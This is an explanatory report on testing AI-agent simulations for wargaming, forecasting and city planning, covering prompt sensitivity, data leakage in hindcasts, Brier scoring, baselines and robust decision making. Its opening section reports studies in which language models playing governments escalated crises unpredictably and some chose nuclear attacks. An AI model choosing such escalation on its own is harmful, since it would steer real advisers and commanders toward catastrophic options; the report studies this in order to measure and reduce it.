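In an earlier experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, each play all eight countries in a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. All five tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on people's ratings of its answers. These models are now several generations old.

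Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral version of this game, which starts without an invasion or a cyberattack. They used a small model, Mistral 7B, with simple changes that any user could make. They ran each set-up ten times and scored every action, from −2 for steps towards peace to 60 for nuclear attacks.

| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
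|---|---|
| Adding a short summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Asking the model to weigh goals against risks before acting | 28% |
| Making the output almost completely non-random | 48% |
| Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting | 57% |

The last request added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, and nuclear attacks disappeared from the runs that included it. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their argument is reasonable for models used as advisers, but it rests on one small model, and a commander may sometimes need to hear an aggressive option.

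The same result is a warning for anyone simulating a foreign government, because the simulation should escalate as much as the real government would, and nobody knows how much that is. If a few words can cut escalation by more than half, a designer who expects a calm rival and one who expects a reckless rival can each write a prompt that produces the rival they expect. Both would then have a hundred runs that seem to confirm their expectations. A staff should therefore ask for results from several reasonable wordings, written before anyone has seen an outcome.

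### Replaying a known war

Researchers could test simulated governments by having them replay a war whose outcome is known. *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023) does this with the world wars, using language models as the agents. This test suffers from data leakage, because the models' training data includes accounts of how those wars ended.

Suppose a model that represents the governments of 1914 well would produce a general war in 90 runs out of 100. A model that has only memorized that an assassination in Sarajevo led to war might do the same, so a simulated war gives no reason to think a model is the first kind rather than the second. Changing the countries' names does not help much, because few other crises begin with the murder of an heir to a throne and a month of ultimatums between two alliances.

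Players may recognise the history a wargame is based on, a problem that predates AI. In 1967, the political scientists Charles and Margaret Hermann published an attempt to simulate the outbreak of the First World War. The designer of such a game can look for people who know little about 1914, but every large language model has been trained on text about it.

If the designer removes the assassination of Franz Ferdinand and the simulated governments keep the peace, the model can no longer copy the outcome from a history book, but nobody can check whether Europe would have stayed at peace. Such a run can suggest ideas to a historian. To test prediction, the game has to cover decisions that governments made after the model's training data ended or have not made yet.

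### What a game between AI models is evidence about

A result such as "war in 14 of 20 runs" could reflect the model, the prompt and rules, or the government that the model is playing. The staff running the game can find out which by changing one at a time. Suppose war breaks out in 20 per cent of runs with one company's model and 60 per cent with another's, and rewriting the prompt in equally reasonable words moves either figure by 25 percentage points. If replacing a cautious government with an aggressive one changes the rate of war by only 5 points, the results mostly reflect the choice of model and the wording of the prompt.

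Payne had each model play both of his fictional states and reports that its style stayed the same whichever state it led. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, changing the model, the length of the discussion or the president's orders altered the results, while changing the players' personalities did not.

A model's choices can also depend on which country it plays. Elbaum and Panter cite a study by Jensen and colleagues in which seven models answered questions about 400 international scenarios and were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain. That may reflect how those governments behave, or only how often people write about their wars. Finding out which would require comparing the models' answers with decisions those governments made.

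Evidence about the models is still valuable to a staff that plans to use one. If Thunderforge or a similar system will suggest military options, the staff needs to know whether it becomes more aggressive near a deadline, and a game like Payne's is a good way to find out. The staff should run the game with the exact model and instructions that commanders will use, and repeat it whenever either changes. To learn how Beijing would respond to a blockade, the staff would do better to start with career China specialists and use the AI players to suggest moves the specialists may have missed.

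## Testing a simulation against simpler forecasts

To find out whether its AI players can predict events, a defence staff has to have them and simpler methods forecast the same events before the outcomes are known, then compare the errors. City councils and finance ministries can use the same procedure, and most of the work comes before the first forecast.

### The procedure

The team first chooses which outcomes to forecast and which simpler forecasts to compare with the simulation. Suppose a foreign ministry has a simulation of a tense border with 40 crossings and wants warning of closures. It might ask whether each crossing will close for at least a day next month. Each question needs an end date and a named source that will settle it. The ministry also lists the simpler forecasts and decides how much better the simulation must be to justify its cost.

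Next, the team fixes the version of the language model, the prompts, the input data, the number of runs and the rule for turning runs into a probability. It needs the rule because the share of runs in which an event occurs is not itself the probability of that event. If past months show that a real closure follows about 15 per cent of the time when 30 runs out of 100 produce one, the ministry can use 15 per cent as its forecast. If the AI company withdraws that version of the model during the test, the test has to start again.

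Then the team runs all the methods on the same day with the same information and gives the forecasts to someone outside the team. When the month ends, the team scores every question, including those for which the simulation crashed. A simple rule, set in advance, is to replace a missing forecast with the baseline's.

Finally, the team publishes everything, including the misses and the number of versions it tried. If it tries 20 independent versions with no skill, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

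### Scoring a probability

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the usual score for yes-or-no events in 1950:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If crossings close in 10 per cent of months, a forecaster who always says 10 per cent scores 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1², or 0.09. In general, a forecaster who always gives the true rate b scores b × (1 − b).

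Suppose the simulation makes 100 forecasts, one for each crossing and month, and sorts them into a risky group and a safe group:

| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Closures | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 5% | 80 | 4 | 3.8 |
| All | 100 | 10 | 8.0 |

Its Brier score is 0.08. The *skill score* compares this with the baseline:

skill = 1 − 0.08 / 0.09 = 0.11

A skill of 0 means no improvement on the baseline, 1 means perfect forecasts, and a negative value means the baseline was better. It helps buyers to check the definition, because *FutureSim* (2026), a test of AI forecasting agents, uses the name "Brier Skill Score" for a formula that has no baseline.

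Squaring the errors encourages forecasters to report the probability they believe. If an event has a 70 per cent chance, a forecast of 70 per cent has an expected score of 0.21 and a forecast of 100 per cent has one of 0.30, where lower is better. If the score were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the expected scores would be 0.42 and 0.30, so forecasters could improve their scores by exaggerating.

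*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how averaging scores over very different events can mislead. Half the questions are coin tosses and half concern rare events with a 5 per cent chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but guesses on the coin tosses scores about 0.125, where lower is better. One who knows nothing about the rare events but does moderately well on the coin tosses scores about 0.10. A ministry that wants warning of rare crises should therefore score forecasts of them separately.

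For quantities such as daily traffic, the team can use the average size of the error in the same skill formula. New York's toll forecast missed the fall in vehicles by about 2.4 percentage points and a no-change forecast would have missed it by 11, which gives a skill of 0.78, though for only one event.

### How many events a test needs

Chance can easily produce a skill of 0.11 over 100 forecasts. To find out how many the ministry needs, it takes the baseline's squared error minus the simulation's for each event. The average of these paired differences is the gain, and their standard deviation is the spread:

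events needed = 7.85 × (spread / gain)²

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gain over the simpler forecast, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the ministry needs about 7.85 × (spread ÷ gain)² events. With a gain of 0.02 and a spread of 0.15, that is about 440 events. Halving the gain quadruples the number, to about 1,770. Gains over strong rivals are normally small, and *Foresight Arena* (2026) puts the realistic improvement over a busy prediction market at 0.01 to 0.03.

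In the border example the gain is 0.01 and the spread is 0.086, so the test needs about 575 forecasts. Monthly forecasts for 40 crossings would supply these in 14 months if the crossings were independent, but one quarrel between the two governments may close many at once. If the paired differences for any two crossings in the same month have a correlation of 0.1, the 40 crossings provide only about as much information as eight independent ones, and the test takes almost six years. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods because one election can settle hundreds of questions together.

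Forecasts of war are much harder to test. Suppose a ministry watches 50 pairs of countries, and war breaks out between 1 per cent of pairs each year. Suppose also that its simulation is excellent, correctly identifying the 5 per cent of cases in which the risk is 10 per cent and correctly giving the rest a risk of about 0.5 per cent. The ministry would still need about 6,500 forecasts, roughly 65 of them followed by war, to show that the simulation beats a constant forecast of 1 per cent. At 50 forecasts a year, that would take 130 years.

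Wars and new tram lines are too rare to show whether a simulation forecasts them well, but its users can test it on related outcomes that occur more often. A defence staff could have its AI players forecast airspace incursions, sanctions and military exercises, and a city council could have its model forecast the effects of bus-route changes. Failure on these tests would be a good reason to distrust the simulation's forecasts about wars or tram lines. Success would be weaker evidence in its favour, because governments may decide to go to war quite differently from how they decide to impose sanctions.

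### Hindcasting with a language model

Live tests are slow, so many teams use hindcasts, which test a simulation against past events. Hindcasts with AI agents are prone to data leakage, and no safeguard fully prevents it.

The most obvious way to keep a language model from recalling outcomes is to test it only on events that happened after its training data ended. But the cutoff dates that companies publish are not exact. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 for the date Presidents Biden and Xi had met that year. It gave no date. When the prompt gave the cutoff as November, it answered correctly with 15 November, though it may have guessed, because newspapers had reported plans for a visit. The model's release date is a safer limit, but few events will have happened since a new model's release.

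Documents given to a simulation can reveal the outcome it is meant to forecast, even if that outcome wasn't in the model's training data. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became internationally known only during the pandemic. A team should give the simulation an archive saved before the events being forecast, rather than a search engine with a date filter.

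The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. In a hindcast run in 2025, the answer to "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" must be no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. At least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published collection had a similar flaw. Testers can avoid this by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

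Telling a language model to ignore information from after the forecast date does not work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because the model cannot reliably date what it knows.

Another safeguard is to disguise the events. Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SocietyBench*, built forecasting questions from five real events, including a conflict between the United States and Iran and the American tariffs. They replaced every name, shifted all the dates in each event by the same number of days, up to 180, and tested whether three language models could identify the original. Restoring the real names and dates raised the accuracy of the probabilities by only 1 point out of 100. Either memory hardly helped, or the models had already recognised the disguised events. The identification test makes recognition less likely but cannot rule it out, and *Detecting Lookahead Bias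 in LLM Forecasts* (2025) warns that masking names leaves subtler kinds of memory intact. Disguise also removes legitimate knowledge, since a model cannot use what it knows about Taiwanese politics if Taiwan becomes "Country A".

A team can also check for recall by giving the model only a date and asking for the outcome. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, did this for past economic growth. They included models trained only on text from before a fixed date, which could not have contained the answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these models still scored up to 0.64, because the date itself suggests what kind of period it was. A modern model could therefore score 0.64 without any recall, so the right comparison is with these models on the same questions. By that standard, most modern models did recall which years had strong growth.

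A popular check for leakage compares a model's accuracy on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, compared five leading models' accuracy on earlier and later events, all of them after each model's cutoff. Four models were still significantly more accurate on the earlier events, which auditors read as leakage, although none could have memorised an answer. The models had more information about the world near their cutoffs. Zhang and Stadie suggest looking for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, or using a similar model with an earlier cutoff as a control. The first method measures leakage only near the cutoff, and the second fails if the older model is much weaker.

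Even a faint memory of the outcome can spoil a hindcast. Suppose that, without any such memory, a model would have given a 40 per cent chance to an event that did happen, for a squared error of 0.36. If a partial memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70 per cent, the squared error falls to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the improvement that knowing the outcome would give.

### The forecasts to beat

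The simplest baseline for an event is its historical rate, such as the share of past months in which a crossing closed, and for a quantity it is often the latest value. Both are harder to beat than they look, because most things change little from one month to the next.

*Reference-class forecasting* corrects a new forecast using the errors in past ones. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea, and Bent Flyvbjerg, who led the study of road and rail forecasts described earlier, developed it into a method for planners. Suppose a council finds 20 finished tram lines and divides each line's ridership by its forecast. The median ratio is 0.5, and 15 of the 20 lines reached at least 0.35. The council's forecast of 30,000 passengers a day then becomes a central estimate of 15,000, with about a 75 per cent chance of at least 10,500. If the line needs 20,000, the council has to explain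 why its tram is different from the others. The result depends on which projects count as similar, and few exist for a congestion charge.

ViEWS, a statistical system run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of each country's deaths from armed conflict. A crisis simulation that cannot improve on these forecasts adds nothing to predictions of where fighting will occur.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, produce prices that can be read as probabilities. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, but were systematically biased in some important areas. Few markets will cover a question as local as one city's tram. Where a market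 exists, an AI system may just copy its price, so Paleka and colleagues propose giving every system the price and measuring how much each one improves on it.

Superforecasters, people picked for their accurate forecasting records, are another strong rival to simulation. Good Judgment, the company that employs many of them, reports in *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) that they scored 0.086 on 16 races, while the prediction market Polymarket scored 0.101 (lower is better). The company assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, where votes were still being counted; a Republican win would have widened the gap. All 16 results came from one night on which Democrats did well, and the superforecasters had been more confident than the market in the Democrats in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, so this is closer to one test than to 16.

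The last baseline is a language model asked directly for a probability, and it has improved quickly. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model scored 0.101 on ForecastBench, an ongoing test on questions about future events, while superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better). In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably caught up. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets.

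One weakness of that comparison is that the institute extrapolates from superforecasters' predictions it last collected in 2024. The forecasting site Metaculus provides a better test by having people and AI systems answer the same new questions. In summer 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference well within what chance could produce (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier, the professionals' lead was 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot in 2026.

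Market prices remain hard to beat. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026. On market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they had been given, and none beat it after correcting for the number of forecasters tested.

The best AI systems on these leaderboards run searches, use several models and combine their answers, but they forecast the event itself and do not simulate the people involved. By late 2026 a council or ministry can buy something close to that standard, or ask an ordinary model a few dozen times and average the answers. Including more models in an average can help or hurt. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* (Funk, 2026) found that including more models improved COVID-19 forecasts in Europe, and that choosing only the better ones gave no particular advantage. On Metaculus, a team of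 all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, far worse than the top ten alone. The COVID-19 models came from specialist teams, so the average probably included fewer very bad ones.

### Many simulated people or one direct answer

Few studies have tested whether a simulation with many AI agents forecasts better than the same language model does when asked directly. MiroFish, the best-known public system, is a free program that extracts the people and organisations from a written brief, creates an AI agent for each, lets them interact for many rounds and writes a forecast.

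Wang and colleagues tested it on their disguised events. At 25 points in each event, each system gave probabilities and dates for what happened next. Scores were out of 100, and a forecaster with no information would get about 50. MiroFish scored 63.1, while its underlying model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, scored 63.4 when asked directly. Two other ways of organising several agents or steps scored 62.1 and 60.5. GPT-5.5, a better model, scored 75.0 when asked once, so in this test changing the model mattered far more than adding agents.

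Each system answered only once, so the 0.3-point gap between MiroFish and its model means little. The study also scored forecasts by their absolute difference from the outcome, which rewards exaggeration, though the language models ranked the same under the Brier score. The study is good evidence that MiroFish did not help much on these five events, but it can't rule out a benefit on other kinds of question.

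WPP's *MiroFish* describes a smaller trial in which the advertising group's data scientist used MiroFish and a single model call to predict separately whether the American stock market would rise on 14 May 2026. Both predicted a fall, but the market rose 0.77 per cent. Even after days of debugging, the trial produced a usable result for only that day, so it mostly shows that the program was hard to run.

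The most favourable result for simulation is in *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (Lin, Yin and colleagues, 2026). The paper's program, ConsumerSim, simulates American households that read the month's economic news and revise their answers to a monthly survey of consumer confidence. The table gives the root mean squared error in points.

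| Method | July 2014 to September 2026 | January 2023 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ConsumerSim | 3.69 | 3.99 |
| Language model asked directly | 4.29 | 4.42 |
| Same as last month | 4.20 | 4.27 |
| Auto ARIMA, a statistical method | 4.09 | 4.03 |

The second column matters more because Lin and colleagues calibrated ConsumerSim on data up to the end of 2022. In that column, ConsumerSim beat the direct forecast by about 10 per cent and the statistical method by only 1 per cent. The direct forecast was a weak benchmark, since it was worse than assuming no change. Lin and colleagues also checked for memorisation and found that ConsumerSim's lead over the no-change forecast was largest in months whose figures the model could not have memorised.

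The accuracy came mainly from asking households to compare each month with the previous one, not from simulating different people. When Lin and colleagues removed the households' identities and economic circumstances, the error on a set of 41 eventful months rose only from 3.84 to 3.85. When they had households rate each month from scratch, the error rose to 24.51. A forecaster could probably get most of the benefit by asking a single model the same comparative question.

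The identities did help to show which groups had moved. In those months, the average correlation between simulated and real changes in the gaps between groups, such as homeowners and renters, was 0.34 with identities and 0.09 without. Lin and colleagues then preregistered a live test. They surveyed 1,034 Americans three times between September and November 2026 and used the first survey and the news to predict the changes. Across 14 pairs of groups, the correlation between predicted and real changes in the gaps was 0.93, or 0.77 without the three political comparisons. Predictions for individuals were barely better than chance, with a correlation of 0.09. A ministry has some reason to simulate households if it needs to know which groups will lose confidence after a tax rise, but very little if it needs only the national figure.

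Letting agents talk to one another may not improve forecasts much either. *Beyond Isolated Investor* (2025) had simulated investors judge which start-ups would succeed. On an accuracy scale of 0 to 100, they scored 35.62 without interacting, 33.64 when everyone talked to everyone, and 36.47 when a more complex method decided who influenced whom. Data leakage probably helped the newer models in that study. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) reports that error fell by about 4 per cent when models from different companies saw one another's forecasts and revised their own. Three copies of the same model gained nothing from doing this, and most simulated towns and cabinets consist of copies of one model.

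A fair test also has to allow the simulation and the simpler forecast the same number of model answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) had 23 small language models answer maths and general-knowledge questions. Three agents debating for three rounds beat a single answer by 3 to 7 percentage points on most tasks. But a debate uses nine answers, and a majority vote among nine independent answers did as well or better. None of the tests of MiroFish included this comparison. In Green's experiments, people who acted out a conflict predicted it much better than people who thought about it alone, so interaction may still help AI agents forecast negotiations, but that needs testing against an equal number of direct answers.

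Most of these tests concern what will happen, but planners mostly ask what will happen if they act. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) lists such conditional questions among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. A simulation might have an advantage because it can run the same town with and without a toll. To test this, the council can record both forecasts before it votes and score the one whose condition comes true. This does not test the predicted effect of the toll, which is the difference between the two forecasts. If the council has 40 similar streets and money to change parking charges on 20, it can choose the 20 by lottery and use the others to show what would have happened without the change. It can then compare the measured effect with the simulation's prediction and with the answer a language model gave when asked directly.

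## Making a decision with an imperfect simulation

A council can test parking charges on 20 randomly chosen streets, but it will build a tram line only once, and it usually has to decide on the line before anyone knows whether its simulation predicts well. The simulation can still help if the council uses it to find out how badly each option could turn out in many different futures.

This way of using models grew out of an argument at RAND. In April 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics there challenged colleagues who championed combat simulations to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were meant to give insight. The sceptics asked what use that insight was if nobody could trust the models' predictions. Steven Bankes, also of RAND, offered an answer in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993). He distinguished models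 that combine established knowledge to make a prediction from *exploratory models*, which show what follows from many sets of assumptions without treating any one as correct.

Robert Lempert and other RAND researchers turned this idea into *robust decision making*, a method for *deep uncertainty*, where experts cannot agree on how likely the possible futures are. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that predictions made under these conditions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

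### The method step by step

The council first lists its options, its goals and the things it cannot predict. Its options might be the tram, the toll and a rapid bus line with its own lanes. An option fails if it costs more than it is worth. The unknowns include population, building costs, how drivers respond to prices and how many people work at home.

The modeller then runs every option through hundreds or thousands of combinations of these unknowns, without needing agreement on how likely each combination is.

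Next, a program searches the results for the conditions that best separate failures from successes. It might find that the tram fails in nearly every future where office staff work at home more than two days a week. The council can then focus its debate on how likely that much home working is.

Finally, the council tries to fix the weaknesses in the options and simulates them again. It could design the bus lanes so that trams can use them later, and decide now how many passengers would trigger the conversion.

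In an early climate study, Lempert and David Robalino compared four policies: a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, both, and neither. They ran each through 1,611 futures. Every future reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000, yet projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten, so they could not use the fit to the past to decide which future to believe. Combining the tax and subsidies worked best unless clean technology spread easily or climate damage was small, and then it did only slightly worse than the tax alone.

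### A regret table

*Regret* is how much less an option achieves in a given future than the best option would have. The table gives invented net benefits, in millions of pounds, for the council's three options, with the regret in brackets.

| | Steady growth | Home working spreads | Fast growth | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tram | 100 (0) | −90 (100) | 140 (20) | 100 |
| Toll | 50 (50) | 10 (0) | 160 (0) | 50 |
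| Bus line | 80 (20) | 0 (10) | 130 (30) | 30 |

Suppose the council thinks steady growth is the most likely future, with a 60 per cent chance. If it plans only for that future, it builds the tram, which could fall £100 million short of the best option. The bus line is never more than £30 million short, although it is not the best option in any of the three futures. A council that wants to limit its regret therefore builds the bus line.

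Probabilities can still be useful. If the other two futures, fast growth and the spread of home working, have a 20 per cent chance each, the average benefit is £74 million for the bus line, £70 million for the tram and £64 million for the toll. If the chance of fast growth stays at 20 per cent, the tram has a higher average benefit than the bus line only when the chance that home working spreads is below about 16 per cent. Councillors who cannot agree on an exact figure for that chance may still agree on whether it is above or below 16 per cent.

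The answer depends heavily on which futures the table includes. Without the home-working column, the tram's largest regret is only £20 million and it comes out best, so a supplier who favoured the tram could get that result by leaving out one future. Looking only at the largest regret also gives a far-fetched future as much influence as a likely one, so analysts often count the futures in which an option's regret stays small. The figures are also totals for the whole city, so they don't show who gains and who loses.

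Planners in the San Francisco Bay Area did something similar with real projects. The *Plan Bay Area 2050 Performance Report* (MTC, 2021) describes how the region's transport planning agency tested 94 projects in three very different futures. The proposals would have cost more than $400 billion, far more than the region could afford. According to *Project Performance Findings* (Tapase, 2020), cheaper schemes such as urban rapid bus lines were the "best bet", while expensive commuter rail had mixed results and mostly benefited people with higher incomes. When a project did poorly, the agency asked its sponsors to improve it or to add other policies, such as cheaper fares. The plan runs to 2050, so nobody knows yet whether the choices were good.

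### Sharing the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people in the United States and Mexico. The rules for running its two big reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, dated from 2007 and were due to expire in 2026. Scientists expect the river to shrink but disagree on how likely any particular flow is.

The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains how the federal agency compared possible new rules for the dams it runs. The bureau combined 400 series of river flows with three starting levels for the reservoirs to make 1,200 futures, and simulated each option in all of them to 2060. One goal was to keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month. Its dam can no longer generate power if the lake falls slightly below that level. The bureau ranked the options by the share of futures in which they met each goal.

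As in the Taiwan wargames, that share depends on which cases the designers chose to run, so it is not a probability. The bureau deliberately included conditions outside the historical record.

The search for failures was more useful. Under the Supply Driven option, Lake Powell would probably fall below 3,500 feet if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over ten years. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) The river averaged 11.8 million between 2012 and 2021, so the option would probably fail if the recent drought repeated itself, whichever climate projection is right.

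The bureau also put a version of the simulation online. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and users had created 356 strategies. Their work helped shape one of the official options.

The seven states that share the river still did not reach an agreement. In August 2026 the Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision* (2026) adopted a ten-year framework, under which the government expects to issue new operating rules every two years within fixed limits. Robust decision making favours adaptable plans like this one, but the method may not be why the government chose it. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) gives the lack of agreement as the reason, and the bureau added this option only after it had published its draft analysis.

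The simulation could show when the lakes would run low, but not who should give up water. Under the rules for 2027 and 2028, Arizona faces a cut of 760,000 acre-feet and California a cut of 440,000, according to Western Water's *The Decision* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Interior's Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026) reports that a legal challenge followed immediately.

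It is too early to say whether the decision was good. When the government signed, the two lakes together held less water than at any time since before Lake Powell began to fill in 1963. Lake levels alone will not show whether the rules were well chosen, because almost any rules would look wise after a wet decade and even the best ones could fail in a very dry one.

Evidence from elsewhere is thin. The website Uncertain Futures describes a Californian water agency whose plan aimed to keep the chance of a shortage below 7 per cent over 25 years. An analysis using robust decision making then identified two major sets of conditions in which the plan was vulnerable. The method can therefore find weaknesses that a single probability hides, but the example does not show that the agency's customers were better off. *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*,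 by Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues, says that practical use of such methods remains limited. *Decision making under deep uncertainties*, by Bonjean Stanton and Roelich (2021), notes the criticism that they do not fully reflect the setting in which people make decisions. Seven states bargaining over legal rights to water are a good example of such a setting.

### What decision-makers should receive

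A council that reads only "the bus line will carry 14,000 passengers a day" cannot tell how far to trust the figure. The report should contain at least six items, shown here with invented entries.

| Part | What the council's report might say |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To compare a tram, a toll and a bus line. Not suitable for setting fares. |
| Inputs | A 2023 travel survey. No local data on tolls, so the response to prices comes from fuel and parking. |
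| Range | 9,000 to 19,000 passengers a day across 500 futures, with a middle value of 14,000. |
| What drives the answer | Mostly how many people work at home, then how fast the suburbs grow. |
| Past errors | The model's last three forecasts were 12, 30 and 35 per cent too high. |
| Who paid | The transport department. The modelling firm also designs tram lines. |

*Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) uses an early COVID-19 forecast to show how a single figure can hide uncertainty. Modellers predicted 510,000 deaths in the United Kingdom if nobody did anything to stop the virus. The figure looks accurate to two digits, but when the modellers varied just one parameter, the forecast ranged from 410,000 to 550,000. Varying all the uncertain parameters together would probably have widened the range.

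A long list of inputs can also make it hard to see the one that matters. The US Department of Energy assessed a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain with 286 linked models and thousands of parameters. The assessment should have stated on its first page that the time water would take to seep down to the waste was uncertain by a factor of a thousand, because that uncertainty made the rest of the detail irrelevant.

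Saltelli and colleagues also warn that a model's results partly reflect its developers' interests. Naming the funder is a simple safeguard, since there is evidence that sponsors have slanted rail forecasts to win grants. Sometimes an honest report contains no forecast. The American epidemiologist Anthony Fauci replied that "there is no number-answer to your question" when a politician pressed him for a figure.

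### How simulations mislead institutions

Vivid output is easy to mistake for evidence. Suppose a supplier plays the council a video in which a simulated cleaner called Maria says the toll would force her to give up her job. Councillors will probably remember Maria longer than any table of the simulation's errors. But a language model generated her speech, and another run might have produced a Maria who welcomes the toll. The council can ask the supplier to generate the interview 20 times and count how often she objects, but even 20 objections would show only that the model's output is consistent.

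Many runs of one model can look like many independent opinions. Averaging removes the random differences between runs but leaves any error that they all share:

total error = √(shared error² + random error² / number of runs)

If all runs share an error of 5 points and each also has a random error of 10, a single run is typically off by 11.2 points, the average of 100 runs by 5.1 and the average of 10,000 runs by 5.0. A second language model trained on much the same text helps only a little. A survey or a street trial is better confirmation because its errors have different causes.

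Consulting real residents takes far longer than simulating them, so a council may also be tempted to skip it. The Bay Area's latest regional plan took nearly three years and drew on more than 17,600 residents, community organisations, advocacy groups and public agencies (Claycord, 2026). But real residents know things that no data set contains, such as which crossing floods in winter, and they can reject all the options and propose another. They also have to live with the decision, and they can vote out the people who made it. AI agents tend to be least accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, whom councils already struggle to reach. A council can reasonably use simulated residents to find confusing questions in a draft survey before sending it to real people.

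Publishing a forecast can change the outcome. Suppose a bridge closure would cause a 60-minute queue if nobody expected one, and each minute of forecast delay keeps away enough drivers to shorten the queue by a minute. If the city forecasts 60 minutes, there will be no queue. Only a forecast of 30 minutes comes true. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that, under fairly general conditions, there is a forecast that stays correct after it is published, but finding it requires knowing how people will react.

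A forecast can also help cause or prevent what it predicts. If a city publishes a simulation in which a district declines, banks may stop lending there and the district may decline as a result. The COVID-19 forecast of 510,000 deaths assumed that nobody would act, but the British government ordered a lockdown a week later, so the actual number of deaths cannot show whether the forecast was right. Modellers should state beforehand what reaction they assume, and the people who score the forecast should check whether that reaction happened.

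### Questions for a supplier

Before signing a contract, a buyer of an AI-agent simulation should put these questions in writing and ask to see the data behind the answers.

| Question | What a poor answer reveals |
|---|---|
| What did the simulation predict before anyone knew the outcome, and what happened? | It has only reproduced the past or looked realistic. |
| How accurate was the same language model when you asked it directly the same number of times? | The simulated people add cost but no accuracy. |
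| Which of your test events happened after the model's training data ended? | The model may have remembered the outcomes. |
| Will you predict our residents' answers to 20 local questions before we survey them? | The agents repeat national opinions or stereotypes. |
| How large are the errors for people on low incomes and people who do not vote? | A good average hides the groups the simulation gets wrong. |
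| What happens if you use another company's model, or reword the prompts? | The result depends on the supplier's choices more than on the city. |
| How much do the results change if you only rename a street? | Random variation could pass for the effect of a policy. |
| How does a price affect a simulated person's choice, and what data did you use to set the size of that effect? | The toll cannot change how people travel, or the response is a guess. |
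| In which futures does each option fail? | The supplier has run only its central case. |
| Can we run exactly the same study again in a year? | Nobody can check the result once the AI company withdraws the model. |
| Do you earn more if the project goes ahead? | The supplier has a reason to favour one answer. |
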